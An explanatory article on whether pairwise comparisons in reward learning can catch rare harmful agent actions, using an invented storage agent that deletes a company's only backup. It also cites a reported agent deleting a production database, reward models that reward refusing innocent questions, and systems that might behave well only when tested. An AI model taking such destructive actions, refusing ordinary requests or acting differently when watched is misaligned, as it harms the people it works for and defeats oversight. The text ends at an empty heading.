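# Whether pairwise trajectory comparisons can detect rare harmful actions in reward learning

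## Reward learning from comparisons, and what it means to detect a harmful action

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a reward, which is a number measuring how well it did, and adjusts itself to make higher rewards more likely. In a video game, the reward is the score. For most tasks people want machines to do, such as cleaning a table or summarising a report, nobody knows how to write a formula for the reward. Reward learning estimates that formula from human judgements, most commonly comparisons, in which a person looks at two attempts and picks the better one.

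The attempts that judges compare have grown longer. An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening files, running commands and calling outside services. One attempt may include hundreds of actions, and a single one can do damage that the rest do not undo. Whether comparing two complete attempts can detect such a rare action depends on what the judge sees and how the training procedure uses the verdict.

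### From verdicts to a trained agent

At each step an agent receives an observation and takes an action. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed, usually by giving each possible action a probability. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat, whose policy might be to switch the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. In a modern agent the policy is a neural network, and training changes its parameters. A trajectory is the record of every observation and action in one run, and a segment is a short stretch of a trajectory. A reward model is a learned function that assigns a single number to each trajectory or to each step in one. Training then maximises this number.

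The work that Lambert treats as the field's primary reference dates from 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran three processes side by side:

- The policy acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts.
- The program cuts pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person as film clips of one to two seconds.
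- Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the verdicts collected so far.

The person could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them. The program recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded pairs the person could not compare. It kept several reward models, each fitted to a different sample of the comparisons, and showed people the pairs for which the models' predictions differed most.

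This took little human time. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. A simulated robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The reward model scored the rest, which makes the method practical but also means that nobody watches most of what the agent does.

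### The Bradley-Terry model

Turning verdicts into numbers requires an assumption about how judges choose. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of A and B, and the expression on the right is the logistic function of their difference. When A and B are segments, each segment's score is the sum of the rewards the model predicts for its steps.

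Suppose A scores 2.1 and B scores 1.0. The difference is 1.1, and the formula gives A a 75% chance of winning. Fitting works backward from verdicts to scores, so if judges have preferred A in three verdicts out of four, it moves the scores until they are about 1.1 apart. The penalty for each verdict is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is 0.29 when A wins and 1.39 when B does. Adding five points to both scores would not change any prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the scores to an average of zero before training the policy. They also assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes however obvious the choice. With that correction, no predicted probability can exceed 95%.

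*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects many justifications for the formula. Perhaps the plainest, given by the statistician I. J. Good in 1955, is a rule that odds multiply. If the odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, they must be 6 to 1 for A over C. If this rule holds for every triple, we can pick any item as a reference and score each item by the logarithm of its odds against that reference. The log-odds between any two items are then the difference between their scores, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

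People were recovering scales from comparisons long before machine learning. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Thurstone observed that the same person judges the same pair differently on different occasions. He used this inconsistency to measure how far apart two items are. The more often people judge one handwriting specimen better than another, the further apart the two lie on the scale. Thurstone modeled the fluctuating impressions with a normal distribution. In the simplest version of his law, two specimens are 0.95 units apart if people prefer one of them 75% of the time, where a unit is the standard deviation of the impressions that one specimen produces. Ernst Zermelo published the logistic version in 1928, for ranking chess players. It is now called the Bradley-Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who independently rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton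 and colleagues note that the two versions usually give very similar results.

For decades, paired comparisons were used mainly outside reward learning. Bradley's later review, *Paired Comparisons*, named food technology, marketing research and sport as fields that used them. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) still lists sport and psychometrics, alongside the training of AI systems on human preferences.

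In TAMER, an early system for learning from human feedback, a person watched the agent and rated its behaviour as it acted. From about 2012, other researchers asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues preferred short clips, partly because they estimated that whole trajectories would have taken about ten times as much human time per comparison. From 2019, laboratories applied the method to language models under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, and OpenAI credited it in the announcement of ChatGPT. For a chat model, an episode is one prompt and one answer, and the reward applies to the answer as a whole. An agent that takes hundreds of actions again produces a long trajectory, so a judge who compares complete runs has far more to review than a two-second clip.

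### Three choices that "pairwise" can refer to

A designer of such a system decides three things, and descriptions of the field often run them together.

The judge may be a person or another AI model. In a pairwise judgement, the judge decides which of two trajectories is better. In a pointwise judgement, the judge scores or labels one trajectory on its own. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert gives the example of an annotator who either rates a sentence about Paris four out of five or says which of two answers about Paris is better.

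The designer also has to choose what kind of model to fit to the feedback. A reward model gives each item one score. A general preference model takes two items together and predicts the verdict for that pair, without scoring either. The form of the feedback does not determine this choice, because ratings and labels can be turned into pairs. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, collected ratings and then made pairs from high-rated and low-rated responses. In mathematics, a designer can label each solution right or wrong, pair a right one with a wrong one, and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the result. An outcome reward model learns from the same labels without pairing and predicts the probability that an answer is correct.

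The objective can be expected reward, which is the average score of the trajectories a policy produces, or win rate, which is the probability that a trajectory from one policy is preferred to a trajectory from another. These can rank policies differently. A policy that does slightly better than another on nearly every run but disastrously on a few can have a high win rate and a low expected reward. Some methods don't build a separate reward model. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) cites work on robots that computes a policy directly to agree with the comparisons, and Direct Preference Optimization, a popular method for language models, adjusts the policy on the preference data itself.

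| Choice | Pairwise option | Scalar or pointwise option |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the judge | Which of these two is better? | How good is this one? |
| What the learner fits | A predicted verdict for each pair | One score for each trajectory |
| What training maximises | Win rate against another policy | Expected reward |

Standard reward learning mixes the table's columns. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings and keeps any ratings as supplementary data. The Bradley-Terry model then turns the rankings into a scalar, and training maximises its expected value. "Pairwise against scalar" can therefore refer to any row of the table, and evidence about one row does not carry over to another. For example, an experiment could show that judges compare trajectories more reliably than they rate them without showing whether a single score can represent their verdicts.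 Proving that no single score can represent some set of verdicts also would not establish whether the judges noticed the harm.

### The storage example

A company asks an agent to find duplicates in its file storage, delete temporary files, archive old projects and report how much space it has freed. Each run takes about 200 actions. The agent does the job competently in 999 runs out of 1,000, but in the other run it mistakes the folder holding the company's only backup for an old duplicate and deletes it.

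Everything before and after the deletion of the backup is good work. The final report may even look better than usual, since backups are large and deleting one frees a lot of space. The deletion is a harmful step, meaning a single action that does damage whatever the rest of the trajectory achieves. It is irreversible, because no later action can undo it. Its severity, meaning how bad the harm is relative to the value of doing the task well, is high. Nothing seems wrong that day, because the company's working files are intact and the loss will matter only when they fail.

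The example is invented, but a similar incident has been reported. On 24 April 2026, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent used a single call to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, a maker of car-rental software. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* described the agent's task as routine. The company recovered its data two days later.

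### What counts as detecting the deletion

Detecting the deletion can mean, first, that the judge notices it. For the purposes of training, a judge has noticed it if the verdict or score would have been different had the agent left the backup alone and done everything else the same. This test concerns only the judge, so a careful engineer might pass it and a hurried contractor reading the final report might fail it before any learning takes place.

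Detection can also mean that the learner traces the harm to the step that caused it. The reward model should give a low reward to deleting the backup, including in runs it has not seen. But even when the judge has noticed the harm, the model may spread the penalty over all 200 actions, or attach it to something that happened to accompany the deletion, such as opening the archive folder. What a learner can conclude also depends on how the two trajectories differ. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug. If a person prefers the path around the rug to the path over it, the learner can rule out every reward function on which walking on the rug is good. It learns nothing about the value of reaching the far side, because both paths end there.

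Detection can also mean that the trained policy avoids the deletion. This is the sense that matters to the company, and it depends on the optimiser as well as the reward model. In language-model training, the objective usually includes a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting policy. Lambert explains that the starting model already has many abilities, which too much optimisation against an imperfect reward would spoil. If training reaches the exact optimum of this objective, it multiplies the probability of each trajectory by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the trajectory's reward. Suppose β is 0.1 and all the competent runs score alike. If the reward model scores the run with the deletion 0.23 points lower, the deletion becomes about ten times rarer, or 1 run in 10,000. If it scores that run 0.23 points higher because the deletion freed so much space,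 the deletion becomes about ten times more common, or 1 run in 100.

A policy can also stop deleting the backup even if neither the judge nor the reward model has detected the harm, for instance because an engineer has revoked the agent's permission to delete that folder. This is good for the company, but it isn't evidence about whether comparisons can detect the harm.

Average performance is a poor guide to whether the policy has become less likely to delete the backup. Christiano and colleagues evaluated their agents by total true reward where one existed, and otherwise by how well the behaviour matched the goal. Those are sensible measures of whether an agent has learned a task, but if a competent tidying run earns 10 points and a deletion loses 100, one deletion in 1,000 runs lowers the average only from 10 to 9.9. Counting deletions directly takes many runs. A policy that still deletes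 the backup once in 1,000 runs has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 test runs without a deletion.

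## How often a comparison contains a rare harmful action

To teach the learner that deleting the backup is bad, a comparison should be a mixed pair, in which one run contains the deletion and the other does not. If both runs or neither run contains the deletion, it gives the judge no reason to prefer one over the other.

### The share of mixed pairs

Suppose a fraction $p$ of trajectories contain the harmful step, and the program draws the two trajectories in each pair independently. The chance that only the first contains the harm is $p(1-p)$, and the chance that only the second does is the same, so

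$$P(\text{mixed pair}) = 2p(1-p)$$

In the storage example, $p$ is 1/1,000, so about one pair in 500 is mixed. A company that collects 10,000 comparisons can expect about 20 mixed pairs. It needs about 1,500 comparisons for a 95% chance of getting at least one. Christiano and colleagues found 700 comparisons enough to teach their simulated robots. With that many, the company would have about a 25% chance of getting no mixed pairs.

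Ten thousand pairs contain 20,000 runs, and a judge who gave those runs pointwise labels, one run at a time, would see the same 20 deletions. If most of the judge's time goes on reading, the two methods also take about the same time per deletion.

Shorter clips do not help either. If the program cuts each 200-action run into ten clips, only one clip in 10,000 contains the deletion, and 10,000 comparisons yield about two mixed pairs. Each comparison takes a tenth as much reading, so the judge sees the same number of deletions per hour of reading.

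The number of comparisons can also overstate how much behaviour the judge has seen, because one run can appear in many pairs. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) formed 52,326 pairs from 324 trajectories. If the storage company did the same, there would be a 72% chance that none of its pairs contained the deletion. If one run did contain it, 323 pairs would be mixed, but all of them would show the same deletion in the same circumstances.

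Rare pairs also have little influence on the fit. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss minimises an average error over pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. Suppose judges prefer the run without the deletion in 95% of mixed pairs, but the reward model scores both runs equally. Correcting this would lower the average loss by only 0.001, compared with a loss of 0.69 for a model that guesses at random. A model that got every mixed pair wrong could still predict 99.8% of the verdicts.

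The same theorem also implies that the exact minimum of the loss reproduces the judges' preferences even for pairs that appear very rarely, provided that a single score per trajectory can represent those preferences and the model is flexible enough to learn it. Rarity would therefore not matter with unlimited data, though it matters a lot with 20 mixed pairs.

### When both trajectories contain the harm

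The formula gives the same value for $p$ and $1-p$. An agent that deletes the backup in 999 of 1,000 runs therefore produces as few mixed pairs as one that deletes it in only one.

Suppose that when a user asks the agent to free as much space as possible, it deletes the backup in 90% of runs. Then 81% of pairs contain two deletions, 18% contain one and 1% contain none. When both runs delete the backup, the judge can only choose the better of two harmful runs, perhaps the one with the clearer report. That choice would train the learner to prefer clearer reports, but not to avoid deleting the backup. A pointwise label for destroyed backups would flag both runs.

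When 90% of runs are harmful, the problem is mostly wasted effort, because 10,000 comparisons still include about 1,800 pairs with one harmful run and one harmless run. The problem becomes serious when the agent does the harm almost every time on a particular prompt. Comparisons between runs on the same prompt determine only the differences between their scores, so a learner cannot distinguish a prompt on which every run is harmful from one on which every run is fine. The designer would have to add a harmless run from another source, such as another agent or a human demonstration.

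### When the harmful run looks better

A pair with one harmful and one harmless run trains the reward model against the harmful action only if the judge prefers the harmless run. In the storage example, the judge may well not prefer it, since the deletion can improve the final report.

Suppose a judge who misses the deletion prefers the harmful run 80% of the time, and a judge who notices it always prefers the other run. If judges notice a fraction $d$ of deletions, the harmless run wins with probability

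$$d + 0.2(1-d) = 0.2 + 0.8d$$

Judges must then notice 37.5% of deletions for the harmless run to win half the time. If they notice 30%, the harmless run wins 44% of the time, and the fitted model scores the harmful run about 0.24 points higher. As in the earlier calculation, a gap of that size would make the deletion roughly ten times more common. Collecting more comparisons of this kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

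If judges notice half the deletions, they prefer the harmless run in 60% of the pairs where only one run contains a deletion. But with only 20 such pairs, there is still about a one-in-four chance that they prefer the harmful run in at least ten.

A judge can notice a harmful action, such as a deletion, and still prefer the run that contains it, perhaps because the other run failed at the task entirely. The learner then receives the same verdict as if the judge had missed the action. An overall pointwise score has the same weakness because it combines harm and quality in one number. Avoiding this requires a separate label for harm.

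### How the choice of trajectories affects the learned reward

Mixed pairs, in which only one trajectory contains the harmful action, tend to become rarer as an agent improves. If training reduces the action from 10% of runs to 0.1%, the share of mixed pairs falls from 18% to 0.2%. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney et al., 2023) studies what happens to a reward model when its comparisons come mainly from a competent agent.

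McKinney and colleagues used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is known, and judged each comparison using that reward. Every reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments, but the agent's training while the comparisons were being collected varied from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. They then froze each reward model and used it to train new agents from scratch. The original agents improved with more training, but the new agents did worse when the reward model came from a longer run.

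In the 8-million-step data that McKinney and colleagues examined, the segments were concentrated in high-reward behaviour, while the 1-million-step data covered the range of rewards much more evenly. They suggest that the reward model was trained on too little bad behaviour to guide an untrained agent out of it. They did not find the same effect in a small grid world. The result still shows that a reward model can seem adequate while its original agent is using it and yet be wrong about behaviour that the agent has stopped producing.

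Evidence from a related problem points to the same conclusion. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) trained models to predict the outcomes of a robot's actions, using 200 expert demonstrations plus 1,000 runs from either an early or a final version of a policy. The early version's behaviour was more varied, and models trained on its runs made more accurate predictions on both tasks tested. This is only indirect evidence about reward learning, because these models predict outcomes rather than preferences.

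Variety alone may not be enough. Tien and colleagues took expert policies for several simulated robot tasks and replaced between none and all of their actions with random ones, which gave runs of very different quality. They labelled every pair using the true reward, so in the main experiment no judge ever overlooked anything. The reward models predicted held-out verdicts well, but the policies trained on them did badly:

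| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success using learned reward | Success using true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front in nearly all the training runs. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, because the two are almost the same until the spoon reaches the face. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The held-out pairs could not reveal the error because they came from the same kinds of runs as the training pairs.

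Tien and colleagues tried to correct bad new behaviour by comparing it as soon as it appeared. In each of 50 rounds, they added comparisons that involved ten runs from the latest policy, but the policies remained poor, so missing coverage was not the only cause. In the reaching task, removing irrelevant inputs such as the arm's joint angles helped a great deal.

Irrelevant features are a problem because each verdict contains so little information. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that a choice between two runs conveys at most one bit. In their example, a robot should pick up the larger box, but the large box is always red and the small one always blue. A reward model can therefore fit every verdict using colour alone. Their method also asks the judge for a short reason. When test conditions changed,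 it was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the methods they compared it with.

Something similar can happen when the comparisons are about harm. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a language reward model that was trained on a widely used set of harmlessness comparisons and gives high scores to refusals of innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second reward model penalises the same refusals. Refusing may have usually been the better answer in the first model's training pairs, which would have trained it to reward refusal itself.

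The clearest recent evidence that adding failed runs helps comes from a robotics paper, *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026). A model trained on 1,709 successful runs, and only to estimate progress through a task, scored successful runs on unfamiliar tasks 0.11 higher than failed ones on average. Training it on comparisons as well, still without any failed runs, widened the gap to 0.22. Adding 1,929 failed runs widened it to 0.46, and robots trained with the resulting model learned faster on the two tasks tested.

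But failed runs made up more than half of that final dataset, a far higher share than one run in 1,000. Most of them presumably failed at the assigned task, which is easier to recognise than a deletion in the middle of good work. The experiment supports including known failures in the comparisons, but it doesn't establish how many examples of a rare harm are enough.

A designer also cannot assume that comparisons on one subject will cover another. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four language datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a general dataset. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82% accuracy, while training on the two datasets that emphasise safety gave 74% and 75%. The experiment did not test the reverse problem, which the storage company faces, of using a reward model trained on ordinary work to judge a dangerous action.

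### Selecting and constructing mixed pairs

A designer can show mixed pairs more often than random drawing would. Pukdee and colleagues' theorem helps to explain why this is legitimate. As long as a single score can represent the judges' preferences, changing how often each pair appears affects how quickly the learner finds the right scores, but not what those scores are.

One way to select pairs is to choose those on which several reward models disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did. This can show a judge a deletion if the pool already contains one. If deletions don't affect any of the models' predictions, however, they won't cause disagreement.

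Choosing which pairs to compare can improve a reward model's ordinary performance. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) found that a reward model trained on comparisons selected by its method chose better answers from sets of eight than models trained on comparisons selected in other ways. But it measured the average score over many prompts, and a harm in one run out of 1,000 would barely change that average.

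A program can also construct a question about a choice the agent has never made. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) give the example of Alice, who is designing a reward for an agent that buys plane tickets. She dislikes overnight flights but forgets to penalise them, because the agent never wrongly picks one during training. Later it buys her a cheap overnight flight. With their method, she would have chosen between two reward functions, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight, and her answer would have revealed the missing penalty.

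In tests with simulated users, questions selected this way worked much better than random ones. But the program could ask about overnight flights only because someone had already listed them as a flight feature.

People can produce the harmful runs themselves if they have somewhere safe to do it. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, built a simulator of a racing game from recordings of earlier drives. A user drove in it for a few minutes and was free to go onto the grass or hit other cars. The user then compared clips from these drives and could give safety as the reason for a choice. Generating clips this way took much less computing than the other methods they tested, and sometimes made the deployed agent drive better. A storage company could similarly let an agent, or an engineer acting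 as one, delete backups in a copy of its system.

Liang and colleagues constructed some of their failures by playing part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its progress. This takes little effort, but reversing a successful video of a robot carrying a glass doesn't show the robot breaking the glass.

Another approach is to copy a good run and insert the harmful step, which gives two runs that differ only in the harm. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model suits data in which the better and worse items arise independently for a given prompt, and a pair made by editing one item into the other strongly violates that condition. The model may still fit such pairs, but the designer has less reason to assume that it will.

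All these methods depend on a person or program producing the harmful action. Suppose an engineer scripts 500 runs that delete the backup and pairs each with a harmless run. The expected number of mixed pairs for that action rises from 20 to 520. If the agent also makes private files public once in 1,000 runs, and nobody has anticipated this, the expected number of mixed pairs for that action stays at about 20. The reward model might generalise from one destructive action to the other, but the feeding robot case is a reason not to rely on this.

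A dedicated search will find some harms the designer did not anticipate, but rarer harms take more searching to find. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that even billions of samples might not contain any input that leads to catastrophic behaviour. Users may also try things the testers didn't, and a capable system might behave well whenever its inputs look like a test. The center proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe from the network's internal structure, without finding an example. In its experiments so far, this has not done better than importance sampling, in which testers sample the inputs they think are likely to cause harm more often and then correct the estimate for the oversampling.

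## From a verdict on the whole trajectory to the step that caused harm

Suppose the judge notices the deleted backup and prefers the other run. The learner still has to infer which of about 200 actions led to that preference. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

### What one verdict determines

When a trajectory's score is the sum of its step rewards, a Bradley-Terry verdict depends only on the difference between the two trajectories' scores. If each trajectory has 200 steps, one verdict gives information about a single combination of 400 rewards. Any other set of step rewards that gives the same difference fits the verdict equally well.

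More verdicts help only if the steps occur in different combinations. Suppose the agent always lists the backups just before deleting them, and never lists them otherwise. Every mixed pair then has one run with both steps and one run with neither. If the runs are otherwise alike and judges prefer the harmless one 98% of the time, the rewards for listing and deleting must add up to about −4. The verdicts do not determine how to divide the −4 between them:

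| Reward for listing | Reward for deleting | Total for listing, then deleting | Total for deleting without listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| −2 | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| −4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

All three rows fit the data equally well. A learner that favors small weights, as many do, would choose the even split between listing and deleting. The agent could then halve its penalty by deleting the files without listing them, skipping the step where it might have noticed they were backups. Even a million more pairs of the same kind would not correct this, but a few runs in which the agent lists the backups without deleting them would, because comparing these with runs that neither list nor delete shows that listing is harmless.

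A similar ambiguity arises between the two trajectories. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that when a reward function ranks a pair wrongly, the learner can raise the better trajectory's score or lower the worse one's. Their method learns a correction to a reward function that a person wrote. It discourages corrections to the better trajectory, so most of the change falls on the worse one. This suits a harm that the person forgot to penalise, but the correction could still spread the penalty across listing and deleting.

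### When useful work outweighs the harm

Even when the learner assigns the penalty to the right step, adding up rewards can also let many useful steps outweigh a harmful one. Suppose a useful step is worth 0.1 and deleting the backup is worth −10. A run with 200 useful steps and one deletion totals 20 − 10 = 10, while a clean run that stops after 80 useful steps totals 8. The model therefore gives the destructive run an 88% chance of winning the comparison.

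Training would still favour a clean run with 200 useful steps, which totals 20, if the agent can produce one. The danger is greater when the deletion lets the agent do more work, for instance by freeing space it needs to archive other projects. Deleting the backup then raises the total reward if it leads to more than 100 extra useful steps. Increasing the penalty to 100 moves that threshold to 1,000 steps, which a long enough task could still reach.

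One alternative is to score each run by its worst step. The destructive run then scores −10 and the clean one 0.1, however much useful work either contains. Some safety benchmarks apply a yes-or-no version of this rule. In *BARC-Bench* (2026), one unsafe action makes an attempt unsafe even if the agent later completes the task. Its AI judge agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 90.0% of the 300 trajectories the reviewers checked. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses the same rule but counts only actions the agent executed, so a blocked deletion would not count.

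Scoring by the worst step discards a lot of information. A run with one deletion scores the same as a run with ten, and a run that does nothing may score as well as one that does the whole job safely. The rule also gives no credit for repair, which is right for an irreversible deletion but harsh on an agent that moves the wrong folder and puts it back.

Checking steps one at a time also lets false alarms add up over a run. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless step in 1,000 will flag about 18% of harmless 200-step runs. These weaknesses matter less in a safety test than in a training reward, which is one reason to learn a separate measure of harm alongside the reward for useful work.

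### Judging the outcome or the decision

A reckless step sometimes does no damage. Whether a comparison counts against it depends on what the judge is comparing. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, contrast two possibilities. In the partial-return model, which most earlier work assumed, people prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards. In the regret model, they prefer the segment whose decisions were closer to the best available:

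$$\text{partial return} = \sum_t r_t, \qquad \text{regret} = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$, and $V^*(s_t)$ is the total reward the agent could expect from situation $s_t$ if it made the best decisions from then on. $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the total it could expect if it first took action $a_t$ and made the best decisions afterwards. The regret of a step is therefore the expected reward the agent gave up by taking it.

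Suppose the storage agent finds an unlabelled folder. Moving it to a recoverable bin is worth 0.9, whatever it contains. Deleting it permanently is worth 1 because it frees the space at once, but there is a 1% chance that the folder is the backup and the company loses 100. The expected value of deleting it is 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0. The agent deletes the folder without looking, and it turns out to contain junk.

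Knox and colleagues also define a simpler deterministic regret, for settings in which each action has only one possible result. It subtracts what the agent received, plus what it can still expect, from what it could have expected at the start. For the lucky deletion, this gives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The three measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Folder moved to the bin | Folder deleted, no damage | Chance that a judge prefers the bin |
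|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return (higher is better) | 0.9 | 1 | 48% |
| Deterministic regret (lower is better) | 0 | −0.1 | 48% |
| Regret (lower is better) | 0 | 0.9 | 71% |

Only full regret penalises the reckless deletion, because it removes the effect of luck. This matters when harm is rare, because at a 1% risk about 99 reckless deletions do no damage for every one that destroys a backup, and a judge who penalises recklessness can learn from all of them.

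Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's preferences better than partial return did in a grid-world driving task. However, every action in that task had a fixed result, so the experiment did not test how people treat lucky outcomes. They suggest that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design can influence which they choose. The regret model also depends on judges recognising a good decision. A judge who does not know where the company keeps its backups may see nothing reckless in deleting an unlabelled folder.

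### Short segments or complete trajectories

Cutting trajectories into shorter segments narrows the search for the harmful step. If a judge prefers one 20-step clip to another, the learner has to search only 20 steps in the worse clip for the cause, instead of 200 in a full trajectory. However, the judge doesn't see any more deletions per hour of reading.

The damage may come after the clip ends, though. Knox and colleagues compare a clip of a car speeding towards a wall with one of a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because the crash has not happened yet. Similarly, a clip that ends just after the agent deletes the backup shows extra free space and intact working files. A judge who foresees the harm may still reject the clip, but a learning algorithm that assumes the judge compared partial returns will infer the wrong reward from that verdict.

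Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated people's preferences. Calculating regret would have taken too much computation in their more realistic environments, so they compared complete trajectories. When complete trajectories start and end in the same state and actions have fixed results, regret and the sum of rewards give the same preferences, so they could use the sum. Using complete trajectories made credit assignment harder, which they suspect made their results noisier. In one of their environments, which simulates insulin dosing, a trajectory lasts 5,760 steps.

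### When accurate rankings give poor step rewards

A model can become very good at ranking complete trajectories without learning useful step rewards. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, tested this with robots in simulation. Their reward model estimates how far a task has progressed, from 0 to 1, and rewards the robot when the estimate rises. They first trained it on successful runs, using elapsed time as a stand-in for progress. They then compared three ways of continuing the training:

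| Continued training | Average success while the policy learned | Success at the last test |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 19.6% | 46.1% |
| Elapsed time and preferences between trajectories | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| Elapsed time and comparisons within a trajectory | 36.7% | 74.7% |

The success rates are averages over four tasks. The model trained on preferences between trajectories picked the successful run in 98.3% of new pairs from those tasks, but policies trained with its rewards did no better than those trained without the preferences. A failed run may contain many good steps, and a successful one may include a dropped object that the robot picks up again, so a verdict on the complete run doesn't determine when progress rose or fell.

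The comparisons within a trajectory supplied that information. If a cup slips from the robot's gripper, the state after the fall represents less progress than the state before it. An annotator can mark this without deciding whether the task was 40% or 60% complete. Similarly, a judge could compare the storage company's situation just before and just after the deletion. This is still a pairwise judgement, but it links the harm to a single step.

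The experiment is limited evidence about ordinary reward learning. The model ranked trajectories with one output and estimated progress with another, and only the progress estimates were used as rewards. A model that ranks trajectories by adding up its step rewards would connect the ranking more closely to the rewards and might do better. Results also varied a lot across the five repetitions, and the failures were ordinary robot mistakes rather than rare harms.

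### How accurately judges find the faulty step

Comparing the moments before and after a harmful step requires finding that step first. The closest well-studied task is failure attribution, in which a judge reads the log of a failed run and identifies the step that caused the failure.

Current AI judges find the step that caused a failure about half the time. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave judges 126 runs that had failed naturally. Random choice was right 11.9% of the time, and GPT-5.5, the best of 11 models in the main comparison, was right 45.2% of the time. In a separate check, the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0%. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a specialised method that identified the responsible agent in 72.3% of its cases but the responsible step in only 50.0%.

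Much higher scores can be misleading. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 runs of 30 steps each from *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark whose designers replay a successful run up to some point and then insert an error. General-purpose judges found the error in 56% to 59% of the runs, while small models trained on the benchmark's labels found it in at least 99.7%. However, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the error in all but one run. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

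The storage company could make the same mistake if it inserted deletions into good runs to create mixed pairs. A learner might detect signs of the editing and miss real deletions. The general-purpose judges had a different weakness. Their accuracy fell by 42 to 46 points when Xu and Gao removed the agent's reasoning. An agent that mistakes a backup for a duplicate will probably give a sensible reason for deleting it, which may mislead a judge that relies on the agent's reasoning.

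Some of the errors reflect disagreement about the right answer. For *ReCast* (2026), three leading models each labeled the root cause of 1,496 failed runs. All three labels matched on 766 runs and only two matched on 346, so people decided the remaining 384. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for more than one acceptable answer by collecting attributions from several perspectives.

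Asking a more precise question about harmful actions can remove part of this ambiguity. *StepSafe* (2026) distinguishes the first action that reveals the coming harm, the first unsafe action, and the first action that makes the harm real or irreversible. Suppose the agent writes a plan to remove the backup, moves the backup to the bin and later empties the bin. These would be three different steps, and a designer could decide how much to penalise each.

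None of these accuracy figures measures how often a judge would find the deleted backup. A deletion command may be easier to spot than a subtle reasoning error, but the judges in these tests knew that the run had failed, whereas the storage run appears to have succeeded. *HINTBench* (2026) sets a task closer to the storage case, in which the user's request is harmless and the judge must decide whether the run was unsafe and mark any risky steps, including destructive ones.

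### Reward models for individual steps

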